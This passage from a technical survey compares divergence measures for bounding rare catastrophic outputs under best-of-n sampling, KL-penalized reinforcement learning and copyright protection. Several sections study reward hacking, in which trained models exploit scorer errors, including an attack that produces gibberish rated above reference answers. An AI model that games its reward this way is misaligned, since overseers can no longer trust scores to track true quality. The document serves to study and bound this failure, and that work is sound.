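For n = 1,000, the divergence is 5.91 nats. Conditioning on the top 1 in 1,000 has the same ratio cap of 1,000 but a divergence of 6.91 nats. Best-of-n has a lower divergence because 37% of the time none of the 1,000 draws is in the top 1 in 1,000, and the output it returns then has a ratio below about 368.

Mroueh extends the bound to the whole Rényi family. At order α it is

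1/(α − 1) × log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ),

which approaches log n as α goes to infinity. In nats, for n = 1,000:

| Order | Best of 1,000 | Conditioning on the top 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.52 | 6.91 |
| 1 (KL) | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 6.65 | 6.91 |
| Infinity (max-divergence) | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Which method has the higher win rate depends on whether we fix the KL divergence or the cap on the probability ratio. Beirami and colleagues define win rate as the chance that the selected output outscores a fresh one from the base model. At 5.91 nats, best-of-n loses about 1 comparison in 1,000, while conditioning loses about 1 in 740. They conclude that best-of-n wins more often for a given KL divergence and comes close to the optimum. But at a ratio cap of 1,000, conditioning loses only 1 in 2,000, as we'd expect from the quantilizer's optimality under a cap.

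### A smaller divergence need not mean a smaller ratio

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so its divergence from the model never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

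With L equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off around n = L. For the 1,000 drafts it can't exceed 6.91 nats, although the formula gives 12.8 for a million draws. Mroueh's proof shows why the formula can be too high. The formula is exact for continuous scores, and merging their values to get the scores of a finite set of outputs can only lower the divergence.

The formula is usually accurate for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a trillion and n = 1,000, this bound is about two millionths of a nat. For questions with short, predictable answers, such as the capital of France, they found that the formula's value was already clearly too high at n = 20.

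The tighter estimate could, as they suggest, help risk teams guarantee that a model stays close to a safe one on average, but it doesn't help with rare outputs. In one of their examples, the highest-scoring of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats and the true divergence is only 1.41, but the rare output is 99.5 times as likely as before, close to the cap of 100.

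### Fixed n against drawing until something passes

Now suppose the score is just pass or fail, with ties broken at random, and a random output passes 1 time in 1,000. A thousand draws contain a pass only 63% of the time, and in the other 37% best-of-n returns an ordinary failing output. Rejection sampling also takes 1,000 draws on average, but it continues until an output passes. With a fixed n, a 99% chance of a pass requires about 4,600 draws.

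In this case, best-of-n reaches its success rate with the smallest possible divergence. It returns a random passing output when it succeeds and a random failing one when it fails, so the relative probabilities within each group don't change. At n = 1,000, the divergence is 3.71 nats, and passing outputs are 632 times as likely as before. That ratio never exceeds 1/p = 1,000, however large n becomes.

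A graded scorer removes that ceiling, so more draws keep pushing the selection towards the highest scores, where mistakes in the scorer matter most.

### What happens when n is large and the scorer is imperfect

Huang and colleagues study reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. They assume that the scorer's mean squared error is ε² on outputs from the base model. The ratio cap and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then imply that the scorer's average error on the output that best-of-n selects is at most √(nε²). If quality is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for n = 100. At n = 10,000 the bound is 1, which is vacuous.

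But n also has to be large enough to find good outputs. Huang and colleagues measure this by coverage, which compares the base model with a better model. It is the better model's probability for an output divided by the base model's, averaged over outputs from the better model. If coverage is K, best-of-n falls short of the better model by at most about K/n + √(nε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Neither this guarantee nor a stronger version of it uses KL divergence. Coverage equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and the stronger version replaces coverage with the largest ratio.

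Their worst case shows that the second term is real. A bad output has a base probability of 1/(2n), and the scorer mistakenly ranks it first. This mistake hardly affects the scorer's average error, but the bad output appears among the n draws about 39% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it.

They generated about 20,000 responses per question and took the best of 8,192, using four reward models. They compared this with their own method, which penalizes chi-squared divergence. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from the base model for two of the reward models, the small OASST and the larger ARMO-RM. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and MATH is a harder set.

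| Base model and test | Best of 8,192, OASST | Their method, OASST | Best of 8,192, ARMO-RM | Their method, ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The ratio cap is 8,192 throughout, so we can't predict from the cap alone whether selection will double accuracy or cut it by a fifth. The comparison also favors their method somewhat, because they tuned its penalty but fixed n. When they tuned n as well, they found that the two methods performed similarly. Their theory predicts this for right-or-wrong answers, because the ideal model is then the base model conditioned on a correct answer, and its average and largest ratios are equal.

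Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win rate instead and show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n still suffers reward hacking if n is too large. To address this, they condition on the top 1/M of scores, which is a quantilizer with leniency 1/M. In practice, this means drawing n outputs and returning a random one from the best n/M. Drawing 10,000 and choosing at random among the top 100 keeps the ratio below 100, whereas returning the single best allows a ratio of up to 10,000. With M fixed, extra draws only make the cutoff more precise.

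Giving up the single best output may lower quality only a little. If quality is normally distributed, then by a standard bound in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), picking the best of n draws improves quality by at most √(2 log n) standard deviations on average, even with a perfect scorer. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises that limit from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations, but it raises the ratio cap a hundredfold.

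### How far can a test at small n be trusted?

Not very far. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Accuracy then improves at first and eventually falls to zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

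n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the second standard deviation is 1.2, it's about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore move the danger point a thousandfold. (Scoring errors with heavier tails than a bell curve come up in the next section.)

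Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that true quality switches between rising and falling no more often as n grows than it does as the score rank rises. Khalaf and colleagues give a stronger result, that quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so one could raise n until quality drops and then stop, but this is too strong as a general rule. Suppose outputs in the bottom half by score are useless and those in the top half are good, except for a useless band between the top 1 in 1,000 and the top 1 in a million. The best of 20 is good 98% of the time, the best of 20,000 only 2% of the time, and the best of 10 million almost always.

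They also show that if a scorer is faulty only in the top fraction δ of its scores, the fault changes average quality by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the catastrophe bound with δ in place of q. In public data with 32 responses per question, they found few cases where extra draws did harm, all in code generation. That is reassuring about n = 32, but not about much larger n. A fault in the top 1 in 10,000 scores could decide the output at most 0.3% of the time at n = 32, but 63% of the time at n = 10,000.

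## Reinforcement learning under a KL penalty: what the divergence alone permits

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and repeats the selection for every request, whereas reinforcement learning builds the selection into the model. The model writes outputs, a scorer rates them, and each training step makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or an automatic checker, which can be used to train a model to reason through maths problems.

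Scorers make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever outputs benefit from them. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × D(Q||P),

where P is the base model, Q is the fine-tuned one and the number β sets the weight of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the reasoning behind it: a policy (a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs) that stays near the base model should stay among outputs where the reward model is accurate. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which amounts to a KL budget.

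A KL budget does not limit the ratio between the trained model's probability of a single output and the base model's. A model trained this way therefore need not have a useful cap on that ratio, even when its KL divergence is known.

### The worst case under a KL budget

Suppose we know only that D(Q||P) ≤ k. How probable can a catastrophe be? Sort the outputs into two bins, catastrophic and not, and write h for Q(C). By the data-processing inequality, the two-bin divergence is also at most k:

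h log(h/q) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − q)) ≤ k.

The left-hand side equals h log(1/q) + (1 − h) log(1/(1 − q)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability h. That entropy is at most ln 2, and the middle term is never negative. Dropping the middle term gives

Q(C) ≤ (k + ln 2)/ln(1/q).

Conditioning with a KL divergence of k nats caps the probability of a catastrophe at e^k × q, where q is its probability under the base model. A catastrophe that is a thousand times rarer in the base model therefore has a cap a thousand times lower. When reinforcement learning is limited only by a KL budget, the cap depends on q only through its logarithm, so the same reduction in q lowers the cap much less.

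If a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a billion and the KL budget is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, conditioning can raise that probability to at most one in a million, because the budget only allows conditioning on an event of probability 1/1,000 or more. For an arbitrary policy with the same budget, the formula gives an upper bound of 36.7%, and solving the two-bin inequality exactly gives 36.5%.

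A policy can reach that limit by drawing from the catastrophic outputs 36.5% of the time and from the others 63.5% of the time, while keeping the base model's proportions within each group. Each catastrophic output is then 365 million times as likely as before, a log ratio of 19.7 nats. Because these outputs are only 36.5% of the samples, they add 7.2 nats to the average log ratio. The other outputs are less likely than before and subtract 0.3 nats, so the KL divergence is 6.9 nats.

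The table gives the highest possible probability of the same one-in-a-billion catastrophe at several divergences.

| Divergence in nats | If the change is conditioning | For any policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 in a billion | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a billion | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a billion | 5.9% |
| 6.91 | 1 in a million | 36.5% |
| 13.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 69.6% |
| 20.7 | 100% | 100% |

For the KL divergence alone to guarantee a catastrophe risk of at most one in a million, the budget would have to be about 0.000006 nats. That leaves almost no room for training, since using all of it on a task the model solves half the time could raise the success rate to at most 50.17%. If the budget stayed at 6.91 nats, guaranteeing even a risk below 1% would require a base probability of about 1 in 10^302.

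Some rewards lead to the worst case. If the scorer gives 1 to catastrophic outputs and 0 to everything else, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has exactly this two-bin form. At β = 0.05 it produces the one-in-a-billion catastrophe about a third of the time. A scorer that bad is unlikely, so we need to know what a more ordinary reward allows.

### When a ratio cap returns

The exact optimum has the same form as for the quantilizer's KL-penalized rival, Q*(x) = P(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z, with the reward r as the score. Here Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the base model. The exponential is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality Z is at least the exponential of the average reward divided by β. If the reward has a maximum, then for every output

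Q*(x)/P(x) ≤ exp( (maximum reward − average base reward)/β ).

This is a true ratio cap, but its size depends heavily on β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a base average of 0.5, the cap is 148 at β = 0.1, about 22,000 at β = 0.05 and about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.01. For a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a billion, the cap no longer limits its probability once β falls below about 0.024.

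With a pass-or-fail reward, the ratio has a second cap. All passing outputs have the same reward and so the same ratio, which can't exceed 1/p, where p is the base model's pass rate. Dymetman shows that the optimum tends to the filtered model as β goes to zero, and suggests that developers choose a target pass rate instead of β. For the 1,000 drafts, where p is 1%, a β of 0.218 gives a pass rate of 50%, 0.147 gives 90% and 0.109 gives 99%.

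All this assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. A neural network may be unable to represent it, and Dymetman argues that lowering β can then favor a policy that is valid more often but distorts the proportions among valid outputs. In his toy example, three valid outputs have base probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two invalid ones have 25% each. Conditioning on validity doubles the probability of each valid output. He compares two imperfect policies. One is valid 93% of the time and keeps the three valid outputs in their original proportions. The other is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, which makes that output 4.9 times as likely as before. Once β is below about 0.064, the training objective favors the second policy, even though it exceeds the cap of 2 that holds under conditioning.

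*RL's Razor* contains a more hopeful theorem for pass-or-fail rewards. It shows that policy gradient, the standard training method, converges to the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence, among the policies that always pass and that the model can represent. If the model can represent the filtered model, the 1/p cap holds at the end of training. But the theorem requires regularity conditions and a convex set of representable policies, meaning that any mixture of two representable policies is also representable. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the convexity condition, so the theorem doesn't establish the cap for an actual language model.

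A policy that exactly optimizes a bounded reward under a KL penalty can still be bad. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze a model with one good output and many rare bad ones, which a judge mistakenly scores higher than the good one. Suppose the base model produces bad outputs 0.1% of the time, their true value is 1 point below the good output's, and the judge rates them 1 point above it. The judge's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is only 0.004, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces bad outputs 96% of the time.

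Checking the judge on more of the base model's outputs hardly helps. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs and experts correct the judge only on the outputs they label. A theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues implies, with 95% confidence, that the retrained policy still produces bad outputs more than 70% of the time after experts label 70,000 samples from the base model. They propose labeling samples from a distribution that favors outputs a model might produce after training against this judge or a similar one. About 1,540 such labels are enough to find all 100 bad outputs with the same confidence. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, recalibrating the judge on such samples reduced reward hacking, while recalibrating on base-model samples did not.

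### Rewards without a ceiling

Reward models usually produce a number with no fixed maximum, so the cap above may not exist. Kwa and colleagues study this case by writing the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the scorer's error. Their result depends on how fast the probability of a large error falls as the error grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and bell curves are light-tailed.

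With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no exact optimum. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof raises the probability of values above t to c/t, for a constant c. This increases the mean by at least about c, while the divergence is about c/t times the log of one over the original probability of those values. With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

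For example, suppose rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³ whenever t is above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds 15 points to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The same gain requires less divergence when it comes from higher rewards. Rewards above a million have a probability of 1 in 10^18, and raising that to 1 in 100,000 also adds 15 points but requires only 0.0003 nats.

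Their second theorem shows that this can't happen when rewards have light tails. A bounded divergence then bounds the mean reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, raising the mean by 15 requires a divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, which build a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, there are policies whose reward goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero and their utility is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the catastrophe is that optimization fails to improve true utility, which is milder than the other catastrophes in this subject.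 Under their assumptions, the vanishing divergence also keeps average utility from falling far, but a rare disaster could still become many times more likely.

Under their fourth theorem, if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without bound as β goes to zero.

The paper's fifth and sixth theorems replace the KL penalty with conditioning on the total score U being above a threshold. When error and utility are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to the base model's level, because a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error and so carries no information about utility. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, average utility grows without limit as the threshold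 rises. Both results are consistent with the 1/p cap, since p goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Independence between error and utility matters as much as light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example where utility follows a standard normal distribution and the error is zero except on outputs with utility between −1 and 1, where it has mean zero and variance 4. Both tails are light and the scorer is unbiased, but a high score threshold selects almost entirely from these middling outputs, so average utility never rises much above 1.

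### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked like bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic base model than a chatbot.

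Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling rates highly. The best one scored 2.24, against a base average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was −1,339.7. A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model has a divergence of

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its average reward rises by only about 0.02. Conditioning on the top 1 in 630,000 outputs would cost the same and gain far more. For a single string this improbable, the KL budget does offer protection: at 6.91 nats, no policy can write it more than about 0.5% of the time. A catastrophe that can happen in many different ways would usually be far more probable than any one string.

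When β is fixed, Kwa and colleagues think this failure is less likely than reward and divergence both growing during training, which may allow utility to grow too. They are more worried about a capped or targeted divergence. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the scorer and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the policy loses little by lowering that quality, and it can use the divergence this saves for more extreme exploits. They also note that the light tails they measured can't explain why earlier experiments found quality falling under heavy optimization, and they suggest that error and utility aren't independent in real reward models. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole explanation for RLHF's success so far.

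Later attacks found nonsense that scored much higher. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring token sequences, whether or not they mean anything. Against the reward model ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, two versions of the attack produced responses that scored above reference answers from GPT-5 97.6% and 100% of the time. So a leading reward model has serious errors that training can find. But this doesn't settle whether the tails are heavy in the relevant sense, which also depends on how improbable the gibberish is under the base model.

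Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of higher order. They prove that a budget on any order above 1 limits the average reward, even for a class of heavy-tailed rewards under which a KL budget fails. The same change helps with rare catastrophes. Sorting outputs into two bins again, and keeping only the catastrophic one, gives

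Q(C) ≤ (q × e^k)^((α − 1)/α)

for a budget of k nats at order α. With 6.91 nats and a base probability of one in a billion:

| Order of the divergence | Highest probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 36.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.0004% |
| Infinity (max-divergence) | 0.0001% |

Most of the improvement comes from moving to order 2.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and measured quality with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs. Under the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept climbing. With orders from 2 to 10, quality typically rose and levelled off. They saw a similar contrast when they trained a model to produce gibberish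 like that in the attack above.

This is reasonable evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence that current training needs the change. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they measured quality with another reward model. They also used the same penalty weight for every order. Since the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, the higher-order penalties were at least as strict for any given policy, which may explain some of the stability.

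### How far fine-tuned models actually move

Published KL figures are often averages per token, while the bounds use the divergence for a whole response. By the chain rule, the total for a response is the sum over its tokens, so a long response can have a large total even when the average per token is small.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on grade-school maths, using a wide range of settings and no KL penalty. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model, but helpfulness scores nearly collapsed around that value. Over a 100-token answer, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats, the divergence produced by conditioning on an event with a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion. Over 1,000 tokens, it adds up to 300 nats, which corresponds to a probability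 of about 1 in 10^130. If a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a billion, 30 nats is enough for both bounds to allow its probability to rise to 1, so even a guarantee that the change was pure conditioning would not limit the risk.

Reinforcement learning tends to move models less than training them to copy worked examples does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning had consistently lower KL divergence from their starting point. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Even without a KL penalty, more than 83% of positions had almost no divergence, and in a more constrained run over 98% did.

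But reasoning models write long responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens. At that length, the divergence would have to average less than about 0.001 nats per token to keep the total under 6.91 nats.

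Another of their experiments gives a rough lower bound on the divergence. They sampled from the base model but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average response, and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. The base model gives each substituted token a probability of at most 50%, since it gives another token a higher probability, so each substitution adds at least 0.69 nats. The total is at least 172 nats per response. To produce that divergence by conditioning, the event conditioned on would have to be less likely than 1 in 10^74.

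The improvement in accuracy requires far less divergence than that. If the gain were spread evenly over the problems, the smallest divergence that could produce it would be about 0.04 nats. Much of the rest may reflect changes of style that do little for accuracy. For instance, the trained model consistently opens with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, which is conditioning in the strict sense, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) likewise reports that the divergence between trained and base models is largest at the opening of a response and falls sharply afterwards.

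The size of the KL divergence therefore doesn't show by itself whether a model is dangerous or safe. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a method without the usual KL penalty moved three sizes of model by similar amounts of KL. The 2.8-billion-parameter model severely over-optimized its reward, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse. Results on forgetting are also mixed. In *RL's Razor*, a curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in how much language models forgot, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets.

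Both of those studies measured D(P||Q), with the base model first, which constrains rare outputs even less. A limit of k nats in that direction allows a catastrophe to reach a probability of about 1 − e^(−k). At 0.1 nats this is 9.5%, compared with 0.7% when the fine-tuned model comes first.

Some developers set no KL budget. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better performance without the penalty. These developers can still measure the divergence after training, but the measurement can miss rare catastrophic outputs. Sabbaghi and colleagues, for example, estimate it from the probability ratios of tokens the model generates. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of a catastrophic output from one in a billion to one in 1,000. This adds only about 0.013 nats to the true divergence, and a test on 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic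 output.

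## Copyright protection: both bounds used for the same guarantee

A language model trained on novels may write thousands of original paragraphs and then reproduce a page from one of the novels, a rare failure that an average can hide. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a mathematical standard for preventing such copying. It derives the standard's guarantee from the max-divergence and then, with an extra assumption, from the KL divergence, so we can compare the two bounds on a single problem.

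Their standard, near access-freeness, follows US copyright law, under which a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. For each protected work, the developer names a "safe" model that never saw the work in training. The deployed model is k-near access-free if, on every prompt, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits.

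The safe model is therefore the base distribution P, and the deployed model is Q. The set C contains every output that closely copies the work. Since the safe model could produce such a copy only by chance, P(C) should be tiny, unless the prompt contains the text. As in an argument about catastrophe, the outcome is very improbable under P, and Q stays close enough to P to keep it improbable.

| | Max-divergence at most k bits | KL divergence at most k bits |
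|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | The log ratio of every output | The average log ratio over outputs from Q |
| Extra assumption | None | The log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its mean, except with probability δ |
| Bound on copying | Q(C) ≤ 2^k × P(C) | Q(C) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × P(C) + δ |

The max-divergence bound follows from adding up Q(x) ≤ 2^k × P(x) over all the copies. For the KL bound, Vyas and colleagues split the copies into two groups. Copies with a log ratio of at most (1+ε)k are at most 2^((1+ε)k) times as likely under Q as under the safe model P. The remaining copies have higher log ratios, and by assumption Q produces such outputs with probability at most δ.

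### Why the KL bound needs the extra assumption

Suppose the safe model would write a certain passage with probability 2^−500, and the limit k is 10 bits. Under the max-divergence limit, the deployed model writes the passage with probability at most 2^−490. That probability can be as high as about 2% if only the KL divergence is limited, by the worst-case formula for a KL budget.

A model that comes close to this worst case writes the passage 2% of the time and otherwise behaves like the safe model. Its log ratio is 494 bits for the passage and just below zero for everything else, so no output has a log ratio near the mean of 9.9 bits. The KL bound still holds, but any useful choice of ε makes δ at least 2%, so the failure term δ includes the whole risk of copying.

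The assumption is also hard to check. To be 95% confident that δ is below one in a million, a developer must draw about three million outputs on the same prompt and find no high ratios. Conditioning needs no such check because its log ratio is constant, so ε and δ are both zero and the two bounds are identical.

### How CP-k enforces the cap

Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half, because training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. The deployed model has to stay close to both.

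Their algorithm CP-k starts from a third model, M, which may have trained on all the data:

1. Draw an output x from M.
2. Compute log₂(M(x)/P(x)) for each safe model P.
3. Return x if none of these log ratios exceeds k. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

An output that passes has M(x) ≤ 2^k × P(x). But discarding the others is conditioning, which raises the probability of everything that passes. If a draw from M passes with probability ν, then

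Q(x) = M(x)/ν ≤ (2^k/ν) × P(x),

so the max-divergence from each safe model is at most k + log₂(1/ν). The threshold contributes k, and conditioning on a pass contributes log₂(1/ν), the familiar log(1/p).

If M recites a memorized poem 75% of the time on some prompt, and the algorithm rejects only the poem, then ν is 25% and the rejections add 2 bits. If M recites it 99.9% of the time, the rejections add about 10 bits, and the algorithm needs 1,000 draws on average. Lowering the threshold reduces k but causes more rejections. One threshold Vyas and colleagues suggest is the median log ratio, which rejects about half of the draws and adds 1 bit.

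They tested CP-k on image models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. To stand in for copyrighted works, they added many copies of two other images. The copies made up about 2% of the data. With a threshold of 500 bits, the algorithm rejected 3.5% of generated images, which added only 0.05 bits to the bound. None of 2,000 images from the resulting model was a copy.

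A cap of 2^500 can still be useful, because the safe model's probability of producing a given image exactly may be far below 2^−500. Vyas and colleagues estimate that probability at about 2^−7,680, which would put the bound on an exact copy below 2^−7,000. The estimate doesn't cover close copies, and if the safe model's total probability of producing something substantially similar is above 2^−500, the bound is vacuous. The 2,000 samples by themselves show only that the copying rate is below about 0.15%.

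A related algorithm by Vyas and colleagues gives each output the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, with no threshold, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the smaller probabilities add up to Z, no output becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as it was under either safe model. For example, suppose each model recites its own memorized poem half the time and the two models otherwise agree. The combined model never recites either poem, and its other outputs are twice as likely as before, which is a divergence of 1 bit.

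### Adding up budgets token by token

A developer can also limit each token's divergence from the safe model. A text's probability ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If token t has a max-divergence of at most k_t whatever came before it, the text has a max-divergence of at most the sum of the k_t. KL budgets also add up, by the chain rule.

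*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) uses this to combine a large "risky" model with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method considers the distributions whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within the budget, and picks the one closest to the risky model's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

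The method has two refinements. Because the models often agree, some of the budget goes unused, and it carries over to later tokens. The method also starts with a smaller budget if the risky model assigns much higher probability to parts of the prompt than the safe model does, a sign that the risky model may have memorized the source.

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of overlap with the original text. The table shows their best results among settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, which is how much more the risky model copies than the safe one. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. Fluency is a score out of 5 from a language model. TokenSwap is a rival method that takes the probabilities of common words from the smaller model.

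| Safe model and risky model | Safe model alone (factuality / fluency) | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma 1.8B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
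| TinyComma 1.8B, Llama 4 Scout | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.47 / 3.75 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 / 4.1 | Missed the 75% mark | 0.56 / 4.46 |

These results are good, but they measure the drop in copying in tests rather than what the theorem guarantees. For the pair in the first row, He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. At the upper end, the guarantee is vacuous for any realistic passage of that length.

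### Is KL the better choice for copying?

He and colleagues also prove their guarantee for the max-divergence. The method then scales up the risky model's probabilities but caps each token at e^(k_t) times its probability under the safe model. They prefer KL because they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive. They argue that courts look for substantial similarity, which doesn't depend on a single high-probability token.

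They call the max-divergence version a strong alternative. They compared the two versions on only one pair, where the max-divergence version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one for factuality, so their experiments don't show which is better overall.

The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because a max-divergence limit on a whole text applies to any set of texts, including all those a court would find substantially similar. A stronger argument for choosing KL is that a KL budget on every token protects against long copies far better than the same total budget on the whole text.

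Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of about 5% (e^−3), so the whole passage has probability e^−600. The total budget is 20 nats, or 0.1 nats per token.

| What the developer limits | Highest probability of copying the passage |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the whole text | 3.4% |
| KL divergence at every token | About e^−351 |
| Max-divergence at every token | e^−580 |

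With 0.1 nats per token, a model can raise the probability of the next token in the passage from 5% to only about 17%, and it would have to produce the right token 200 times in a row. Carrying over unused budget doesn't help, because copying is most likely when the budget is spread evenly across the tokens. The 3.4% in the first row requires a model that selects the passage at the start and then recites it with near certainty, which the per-token limit forbids.

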